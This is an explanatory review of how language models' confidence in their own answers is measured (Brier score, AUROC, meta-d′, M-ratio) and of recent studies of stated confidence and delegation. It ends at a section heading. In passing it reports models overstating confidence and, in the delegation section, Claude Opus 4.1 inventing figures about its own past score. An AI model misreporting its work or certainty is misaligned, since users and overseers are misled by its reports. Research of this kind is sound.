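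ECE also gives a model no incentive to report its actual confidence in each answer. A model can reach an ECE of 0 in the long run by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as rater A does. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. It is hard to use with stated confidence because a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the total infinite, and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced many such answers in Dai and Wang's tests.

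Comparing Brier scores between models is risky. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the relabelled rater B, even though its forecasts don't help identify which answers are wrong. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasts concern exactly the same situations. Two weather forecasters can meet this condition by predicting rain for the same days, but two language models that answer the same questions still predict different events, because each predicts its own errors.

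Forecasters often account for differences in difficulty with a skill score, which compares a forecast's score with that of a reference forecast. If the reference forecast always states the average accuracy, the skill score is 1 − Brier/uncertainty. Rater A then scores 0, rater B −0.20, and the relabelled rater B 0.34. Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper, though for the Brier score the benefit of dishonest forecasts becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

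### Why AUROC rises with ability

AUROC is unaffected by the overall level of confidence, but it still depends on how good the model is at the task. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who guesses on a two-choice test. Half of the answers are right by luck, and nobody could tell the lucky answers from the unlucky ones, however good their self-knowledge. As ability grows, more of the right answers are based on strong evidence, and the remaining errors come mostly from borderline cases. The same skill at judging evidence then separates right answers from wrong ones better.

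Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, makes this precise. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone. The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single value of internal evidence. For negative sentences these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and for positive sentences they follow another with the same spread and a higher mean. The model answers "positive" when the value exceeds a cutoff, the criterion. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and it measures ability at the task. A researcher can calculate it from the answers:

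d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, F is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and z converts a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, d′ = z(H) − z(F) is about 1 − (−1) = 2. A model that favors the answer "positive" might have an H of 0.93 and an F of 0.31. Its accuracy is lower, 81% instead of 84%, but its d′ is still about 2, so d′ separates ability from a preference for one answer.

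In this theory, an ideal rater is more confident the farther the evidence lies from the criterion. A "positive" answer is more likely to be correct when the evidence is far past the criterion than when it is just past it. The theory therefore determines the highest AUROC a rater can reach at each level of ability. The table assumes equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a criterion halfway between the means, and a fine-grained confidence scale.

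| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A model with perfect self-monitoring can therefore have an AUROC of only 0.66 on a hard task, while one with mediocre self-monitoring can reach 0.80 on an easy task. Task difficulty also affects AUROC in experiments with people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on existing data from two-choice tasks. AUROC rose by more than two standard deviations on average from the hardest to the easiest version of a task, although there is little reason to think that people monitor themselves better when a picture has more contrast. Mixing easy and hard topics in a test set can also raise AUROC.

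### From d′ to meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists correct for ability by reading the table backwards. They look at how the confidence ratings separate right from wrong answers, and ask what d′ an ideal rater would need to produce these ratings. This value is meta-d′. Dividing it by the d′ from the answers themselves gives the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Suppose a model is right 93% of the time, so its d′ is 3, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.80. An ideal rater with a d′ of 2 would have the same AUROC, so the model's meta-d′ is about 2 and its M-ratio about 0.67. A model with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66 has an M-ratio of 1. Its confidence is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it uses all the available information. The actual calculation uses the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, counted separately for the two possible answers,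 rather than the AUROC. It finds the meta-d′ that makes these counts most probable while keeping the criterion in the same position relative to d′.

Servajean and Servajean found a case where AUROC and the M-ratio disagree. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks: judging the tone of a sentence, deciding whether a sentence was spoken or written, and detecting whether a "the" had been removed. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on the tone task than Mistral had on the spoken-or-written task, despite a lower M-ratio, because the tone task was much easier. The M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, while their AUROCs rose and fell with d′. For models compared on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed. AUROC is therefore reasonable for comparing models of similar ability on one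 test, but poor for comparing a model's self-knowledge across subjects.

The correction is reliable only if the two distributions are normal with equal spread and the answer and the confidence draw on the same evidence. A reasoning model may violate the second assumption, because it can recheck an answer before rating it. Its M-ratio can then exceed 1, and Liu and colleagues note that this means the confidence contains information beyond what produced the answer. The M-ratio also takes extreme values when d′ is close to 0, because it is calculated by dividing by d′.

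In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio depended much less on task difficulty than AUROC did, though it fell slightly on easier tasks. It also rose somewhat when people gave higher confidence ratings overall. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues fit a similar model to language models' answers to two-choice questions, but use the difference between the two abilities instead of the ratio. Rahnev's results support using the ratio, because the difference meta-d′ − d′ overcorrected for difficulty about three times as strongly.

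### Questions without two options

Most questions people ask a chatbot don't have two fixed options, so d′ has no clear meaning for them. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that the M-ratio shouldn't be used for open-ended questions. A model asked to name a capital isn't choosing between two alternatives, so the shares H and F can't be calculated. If researchers replace the two kinds of sentence with "right" and "wrong" and treat the confidence levels as ratings, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and their ratio stays near 1 however well the model judges its own answers. An earlier version of Cacioli's paper used the M-ratio in this way. The models' M-ratios followed the relative spread of confidence among right and wrong answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.95), which means they measured how far the equal-spread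 assumption failed.

The objection probably applies to Dai and Wang's M-ratios too, since their questions included school mathematics problems. It is safer to use those figures to compare rating scales than to estimate what share of the available information a model uses.

Cacioli replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of the outcomes, which measures the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before its confidence is known. The numerator is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. For the ten answers, H is 0.97 bits. Knowing which of rater B's two confidence levels an answer has leaves 0.71 bits on average, a reduction of 0.26 bits, or 26%. Rater A's confidence doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. The measure doesn't assume bell curves and works with any number of options. Small samples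 inflate it because random differences between groups count as information. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffles the confidences thousands of times and subtracts the average shuffled score from the original.

This measure accounts for how often the model is right, but it includes no comparison with an ideal rater, so it doesn't show whether 26% is all that anyone could have known. It also ranked Cacioli's four models exactly as AUROC did, so its advantage is mostly theoretical for now.

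### Accuracy after abstention

For someone deciding how to use a model's answers, the most direct measure is the accuracy of the answers that remain when the system withholds the least confident ones. Coverage is the share of questions the system still answers. If it keeps only the six answers that rater B rated 0.95, coverage is 60% and accuracy rises from 60% to 83%. With rater A, expected accuracy stays at 60% whichever answers the system keeps. Shrivastava and colleagues' score summarizes this measure in one number by averaging accuracy over all cutoffs.

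Cacioli calculated accuracy at 50% coverage for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence rather than a confidence the model stated. The last column of the table divides the gain by the gain a perfect ranking would have achieved.

| Model | All answers | Most confident half | Gain in points | Share of possible gain |
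|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 74.0% | 26.3 | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 82.8% | 24.4 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 80.1% | 17.4 | 47% |

Gemma is the most accurate model when each has to answer every question, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the most accurate when each can skip half. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is therefore the best choice for a user who can send the skipped questions to a person. The table also shows that the raw gain in accuracy is an imperfect measure of self-knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Base gains the most points partly because it has the most errors to remove, and it ranks second when the gain is measured as a share of the largest gain possible.

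The result also depends on the chosen coverage. A hospital that can review one answer in twenty needs to know the accuracy at 95% coverage, and the most accurate model at 50% coverage may not be the most accurate at 95%. If the system has to decide whether to accept each answer as it arrives, someone has to set a confidence threshold in advance, and the coverage on new questions may differ from the target.

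### Who decides that an answer is right?

All these measures assume that the outcome c_i is recorded correctly, but in most studies a program assigns it, and the program makes mistakes. Mistakes unrelated to confidence pull the AUROC towards 0.5, which makes every method look weaker without favouring any of them. If a grader flips a random 10% of the labels in a large set of answers like rater B's, the AUROC falls from 0.79 to about 0.73.

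Grading mistakes do more damage when they correlate with confidence. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that such mistakes bias the comparison between methods, and show this with answer length. Many studies graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which tends to mark long answers as wrong because the extra words lower the overlap. A confidence measure based on the probability of the whole answer also falls with length, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. The measure therefore gets credit for giving low scores to long answers that were marked wrong, even if they were correct. In the paper's tests, answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty measures when word overlap decided what was correct, but came last when another language model compared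 the answers with the reference.

Language-model graders were among the grading methods that agreed best with human labels on 450 answers, and Santilli and colleagues recommend them. But they warn against using the same model to grade answers and to estimate confidence, because its mistakes in the two tasks could coincide. For example, a model that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia may assign high confidence to that answer and also mark it correct.

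Cacioli's paper shows how much the grader can affect these scores. The first grader compared each answer with a list of accepted answers, and often failed when the right name was inside a longer sentence. Human checks showed that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the grader raised Mistral-7B's measured accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered the AUROC of its confidence from 0.855 to 0.792. Mistral also dropped from first to third of the four models on the information measure. Cacioli withdrew a finding, reported in earlier versions of the paper, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Even the corrected grader isn't reliable. In a further check covering seven models, 18% of the answers it rejected were right.

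### One attempt or the success rate?

Even a perfect grader leaves a choice open, because a model that samples its answers may be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish between scoring a confidence against a single answer and scoring it against μ, the model's success rate on the question over many attempts. Averaged over attempts, the two Brier scores for a question differ by a fixed amount:

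average of (s − c)² = (s − μ)² + μ × (1 − μ)

The same formula used to show that the Brier score is proper applies here, with the success rate in place of the true probability. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal rating before an attempt is 60%. That rating scores 0 against the success rate and an average of 0.24 against single attempts, which is the lowest average possible for a prediction made before the attempt.

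AUROC has a similar ceiling. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of a test and a 30% chance in the other half. A rater that predicts these rates exactly reaches an AUROC of only 0.81 when scored on one attempt per question, because some attempts at the easy questions fail and some at the hard ones succeed. This ceiling doesn't apply to ratings made after the model answers.

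The right target for scoring a prediction depends on how the prediction will be used. A user with one answer needs to know whether it is right, while a system that decides which questions deserve more attempts needs the model's success rate on each question. Yang and colleagues tested a hypothetical predictor that is always correct about whether one sampled answer is right and uses that result, 1 or 0, as its estimate of the success rate. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, its mean squared error was 0.054 when it predicted the success rate of a single attempt and 0.154 when it predicted the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If the model solves a problem six times in ten, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 64 attempts, but this predictor puts that chance at zero when the sampled answer is wrong.

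The success rate on each question has to be estimated from many graded attempts. With 30 attempts, the number Kadavath and colleagues used, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points when the true rate is 60%.

### When there are few errors

As models improve, a test contains fewer errors to predict, and the scores become less certain. The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on how many answers are in the smaller group, correct or wrong. If a model answers 500 questions and gets 25 wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.70 and 0.90. With 250 wrong answers, the standard error would be about 0.02. If two models each get about 25 of the 500 questions wrong and their AUROCs differ by 0.05, they may well be equally good at predicting their errors. High confidence is also hard to verify. If a model states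 100% confidence in a hundred answers and all are right, its true error rate on such answers could still be as high as 3%.

Another problem with ECE is that it can't fall below 0, so chance differences can only raise the score of a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives ten answers a confidence of 60% each, and each does have a 60% chance of being right. Exactly six will be right only about one time in four, and the average ECE is 0.12. With 1,000 answers in one group, the average is about 0.01, and with the same 1,000 spread evenly over ten groups, it can be up to about 0.04. An ECE of 0.03 may therefore be due to chance alone. Sun and colleagues derive a confidence interval for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the interval includes 0, the data are not enough to tell the model from a calibrated one. They also found that the bootstrap, a common method that recalculates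 a score on random resamples of the data, gives intervals that miss the true value too often, especially when the calibration error is small.

Meta-d′ needs the most data. In Rahnev's analysis, estimates from two halves of a person's trials agreed poorly with only 50 trials and well with 100 or more, but those tasks were hard enough to produce plenty of errors. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 sentences for each estimate, and 20,000 for the tone task, where the models' d′ was above 3 and errors were rare.

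## How well do current models predict their errors when asked?

For most models, stated confidence helps predict which answers are wrong, but how much it helps varies widely with the model and the kind of question. The main tests date from 2025 and 2026, and the newest models in them are Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In most of these tests, the model answers a multiple-choice question and gives its confidence as a number in the same response. A good score shows that the number is useful on that test, but it is not yet evidence of self-knowledge.

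### Overconfidence depends on difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and registered their analysis plan in advance. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%. If every question set counts equally, the published figures give an average confidence of about 80% and an average accuracy of about 73%. Averaged over the 11 models, confidence was higher than accuracy on some sets and lower on others.

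| Question set | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |
| True/false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
| Predicting age at death (LifeEval) | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| Science trivia | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 173 | 82% | 94% |

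The prompt presented the supplied answers as the model's own, but the models hadn't written them. The models' confidence in these answers is therefore weak evidence about self-monitoring. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%.

The logic puzzles show that whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident depends on how hard the questions are for that model. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved more than 95% of the puzzles, while the other seven models solved fewer than half. GPT-4o looked overconfident, with an average confidence of 86% when it solved only 36%. o3 looked underconfident because it solved 97% with an average confidence of 82%.

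Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. They call this the *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. To test this in models, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty and keeps everything else the same. A prompt might be about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability is the sum of his chances of dying at each age in that range, taken from official US life tables.

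When guesses had to be within one year to count as correct, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being correct on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. When guesses had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Accuracy rose by 82 percentage points between the two conditions, while confidence rose by only 46. If confidence rises only about half as much as accuracy, it must be too high on the hardest questions, too low on the easiest, or both. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the test is.

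Not all models given the same test were overconfident. o3's confidence was below its accuracy on the logic puzzles, the reading questions and both kinds of trivia, and almost equal to it on LifeEval.

Programming tasks have produced more uniform results. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately to attempt the tasks. They switched reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task before predicting. Every model, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted more successes than it achieved. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't.

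### Accuracy and monitoring

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict their errors better as they become more accurate, which would shrink the problem without special effort. They gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had written themselves and kept private. A quarter of the questions require picturing a physical scene, such as a marble in an overturned mug with a hole in it. Others ask for precise calculations or for a particular word in a well-known book. The last quarter are about facts a model can't know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

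Each model answered every question three times. The table gives the average Brier score and accuracy, and the skill score calculated from them. A model that always states its average accuracy has a skill score of 0.

| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.35 |
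| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.05 |
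| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | −0.48 |

Picking one of the four options at random and stating 25% every time gives a Brier score of 0.1875. The last five models in the table did worse than that, but so would a model that is right 69% of the time and always states 69%, which would score 0.21. By the skill score, which allows for differences in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave slightly useful confidences, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as if they had stated the same confidence every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

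More accurate models tended to predict their errors better on this test, but only loosely. The five models that did worse than the random guesser are among the six least accurate. But at the top, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 and only tied with it on the Brier score, so Opus's confidence was more informative. Opus was also underconfident in all four categories, another exception to the usual overconfidence. GPT-5 Nano's position is less certain because it refused to answer 19% of the time, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues count a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated by construction.

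A much larger test shows more clearly that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how well it predicts its own errors. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 both answered 95.1% of questions correctly, but Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of only 0.731. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.649, well below the 0.793 of GPT-oss-20B, a small open-weight model from the same company.

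A new model may have a higher AUROC than its predecessor because it is better at recognizing its errors, or only because it has stopped making the confident mistakes that lowered the old score. To distinguish the two, Cacioli examined how a newer model handled the questions that its predecessor had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70.

| Change of model | AUROC | Confident errors of the older model | Share the newer model corrected | Change in confidence on the rest |
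|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.565 to 0.771 | 321 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.708 to 0.798 | 80 | 35% | −7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 0.798 to 0.792 | 66 | 38% | +0.2 points |

Gemma 4 mostly learned the answers. It also made 32 errors on questions that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 91%. Opus 4.5 seems to have become less confident about the kind of question that Opus 4.1 got wrong, without identifying which of its own answers were still wrong. Its confidence fell on the errors that remained, which Cacioli regards as a real gain in monitoring, but it fell by about as much, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions it now got right.

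Barkan and colleagues found a similar difference between developers. On the Python tasks, the more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at separating successes from failures. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, and several had a higher AUROC than most Claude models. More accurate models therefore aren't reliably better at predicting their own errors, though one developer's models have improved at both.

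### One model across subjects

A model's confidence can be nearly useless in some subjects even if its overall score doesn't show it. Cacioli sorted the MMLU questions into six groups of 250 and averaged each group's AUROC over the 33 models.

| Subject group | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Applied and professional (such as law, medicine and accounting) | 0.750 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 |
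| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 |
| Natural science | 0.662 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 |

The top and bottom of this ranking are reliable. When Cacioli recalculated the averages on 500 random resamples of the questions, the applied group came first every time, and formal reasoning and natural science were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. The order of the groups in between could be due to chance. The models were least accurate on the applied group (82.8%), so easier questions don't explain why it came first. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, which a model either has or lacks, while formal problems allow plausible steps that end in a wrong answer. Nobody has tested this explanation.

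The paper's first version gave 0.742 for the applied group, a figure later corrected because the software had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it found none in a reply. This happened in 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B and made the model seem unusually bad at judging its answers, with an AUROC of 0.530. On the 518 remaining usable replies, its AUROC is 0.800.

The averages don't show where a particular model is weak, and a single model's scores by subject are generally too unstable to show it either. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in one half barely predicted the pattern in the other (a typical correlation of 0.16). The typical model made only about 20 errors in each subject group, too few for a reliable AUROC. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, but this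 is weak evidence of a problem with science, especially since its run stopped after 981 questions.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on the type of question. Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer 24 numerical questions and rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10. Its confidence correlated moderately with whether it was right (rank correlation 0.55), though with so few questions the true value could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80. On 12 factual questions with a scale of 0 to 100, it gave a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other. The grading program marked four of the 12 answers wrong, one of them only because the model had included a Nobel laureate's middle initial.

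Sending every answer with a confidence below 80 to a person would have caught none of these errors. Oliveira concludes that a model can adjust its confidence well on one task and not at all on another. However, the two tasks used different scales as well as different questions, and twelve questions are very few. The same model had an AUROC of 0.728 on 1,360 questions in Cacioli's test, so its confidence is not generally this uniform.

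### Does reasoning help?

Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in age and size too. Varying the amount of reasoning in a single model is more informative. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. Scores varied between runs by roughly 0.01, so there is a modest gain from low to standard effort and no sign of a further gain at high effort. Cacioli tested two closely related versions of Qwen3 Next 80B, and the one trained to reason had the higher AUROC, 0.745 against 0.637. Both results agree with the earlier finding in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that reasoning models are better calibrated in most settings.

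LifeEval showed a larger difference. The average correlation between stated confidence and the real probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six others, and the average ECEs were 0.037 and 0.150. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Michael and colleagues used another language model to check the written reasoning for specific table values, and found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the same check found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, whose ECEs were also low (0.04 and 0.06). On the science trivia, where nearly all the models were highly accurate, the two groups had almost the same ECE.

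The benefit seems to disappear in long tasks. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real problems in software projects. The models worked on each task by repeatedly calling tools, for example to read files or run code. They estimated their chance of success after each call and again after submitting their solution.

Most models' estimates didn't improve as they learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve, which at first raised their AUROC, but then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. The reasoning models were no better than the others and sometimes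 worse. GPT-5.1 with reasoning off was among the four that improved, but GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning was not. Perhaps reasoning about a short question exposes mistakes, while in a long task each completed step makes success seem nearer even if the approach is wrong.

Showing a model its past failures helped some models more than others. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and told it after each accepted contract whether it had succeeded. Every model's average predicted chance of success stayed above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates a little, accepted far fewer contracts and made a profit, but it got no better at identifying the tasks it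 would fail, as measured by AUROC. The models' decisions were broadly rational given the probabilities they stated, which suggests that they lost money mainly because those probabilities were too high.

### Comparisons with people

Comparisons with people rely on small, unusual samples. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, one volunteer answered the 200 questions with internet access and one minute for each. They got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, just behind the two best models. Their skill score, about 0.50, was higher than any model's. One person with a search engine can't represent people in general, but the result shows that the best models still had room to improve.

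*GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) compared models with experienced quiz players. Each of its 243 questions is a series of clues that get easier, and a team buzzes as soon as it is confident enough to answer. Seventeen human teams took part in 93 matches, 55 of them against GPT-4, GPT-4o or Mistral 7B. The models tended to buzz with wrong answers more often than the people did, and with right answers less often. In a separate survey of 15 players, people who had the right answer buzzed more than half the time on most questions, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. Most of the players were less accurate than the best models, so greater knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

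These results describe models that are now old, and the competition's questions were written to mislead GPT-3.5 while staying clear to people. During the matches, a program buzzed for each model when the token probabilities of its answer passed a threshold, so human judgement was compared with those probabilities rather than with the model's stated confidence. Sung and colleagues collected stated confidence separately and found an ECE of 0.22 for GPT-4o, but they had no equivalent figure for the players.

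Oliveira's 69 volunteers came mostly from professional networks, and 88% used AI daily. Across 125 of their answers, confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with being right, while the eight models' correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. The human figure is an ordinary correlation and the models' figures are rank correlations, and the two can differ a lot with so few questions. GLM-5, for example, has the lowest rank correlation, 0.12, but its published score corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.56. None of Oliveira's five tasks met the reliability standard set before the volunteers took part. Barkan and colleagues cite another experiment, by Trent Cash and others, in which models predicted their performance on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people or better. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that either people or models are better at predicting their own errors.

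### The newest models

Searches in early December 2026 found no published test of stated confidence for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of the studies above includes Gemini 4. The closest evidence is Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 5, which reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. This finding is about the tone of the answers, and a model that sounds too certain might still give a reasonable numerical estimate of its confidence when asked.

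The existing tests may also be too easy for the newest models. On MMLU, a model as accurate as Claude Opus 4.6 makes only about 75 errors in 1,500 questions, or about a dozen per subject group. Measuring how well stronger models predict their errors will require questions they still often get wrong, and the hard-easy effect makes overconfidence more likely on such questions.

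## What do models' choices to answer, withdraw or delegate show?

Monkeys can't report how confident they are, so psychologists infer it from their choices. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes the classic opt-out task, in which an animal can attempt a problem for a large reward or skip it for a small but certain one. Over many hundreds of trials, monkeys learn to skip the problems they would probably fail. In other experiments, the animal answers first and then bets on its answer. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarizes one by Kornell, Son and Terrace, in which rhesus monkeys tried to pick out a picture they had seen before and then touched one of two icons. One icon gave a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other always gave a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after right answers than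 after errors. Researchers disagree about how much self-awareness this requires.

Language models can state their confidence as a percentage, but some researchers prefer to study their choices. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that models have learned from so much human writing that they can produce convincing introspective reports without consulting anything internal. A choice with a payoff doesn't rely on self-description. It may also provide information that a stated number doesn't, since a model that writes "95" after most of its answers might still skip the questions it is less likely to get right if skipping earns points.

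### The Delegate Game

Ackerman tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. As a baseline, each model first answered 447 difficult science questions and 500 factual ones alone. Both groups had a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, which made four question sets.

In the game, the prompt begins with 50 earlier questions, the model's answers to them, and whether a simulated teammate got each one right. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the number the team gets right. If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%.

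A model could play fairly well by delegating questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, share of characters that aren't letters and, for the science questions, human difficulty rating. For models with available token probabilities, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting *partial correlation* measures how closely the model's choice to answer follows its baseline correctness after accounting for these controls.

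Many models did better than chance, and newer models generally did better than older ones, but the highest partial correlation was only 0.3. Baseline correctness therefore accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation that the controls left unexplained. This is partly because the models' token probabilities at baseline were a weak guide to which answers were right, with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with the entropy of the token probabilities over the answer options, which measures how undecided the model was rather than whether it was right. These correlations reached almost 0.5.

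An interim report on the same experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, lists Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek as the models with a significant relationship on all four question sets. Only Sonnet 3.5 used its information well enough for the team to score higher than its better player would have alone. The team's margin was 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

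The other models failed for several reasons. Some rarely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, answered too often in almost every test. Grok 3 delegated too often. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those at baseline. The baseline is also an imperfect standard, because models changed their baseline answers on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

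Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. In most cases, their choices to delegate followed baseline entropy more closely than their stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less closely. This supports studying choices, though only for models with available token probabilities. Claude Opus 4.1 provides another reason to study choices, because its explanations of them included figures that Ackerman reports it invented. It put its score on the 50 earlier questions at 22% in one reply and at 64% in others.

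The correlations could also arise without self-assessment. The answer letters and the option to delegate compete as possible next tokens, so a strong preference for one answer leaves less probability for delegating. Ackerman tested this by having some models first write only whether they would answer, then give the answer in a later step. The correlations with entropy weakened but generally remained.

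### The Second Chance Game

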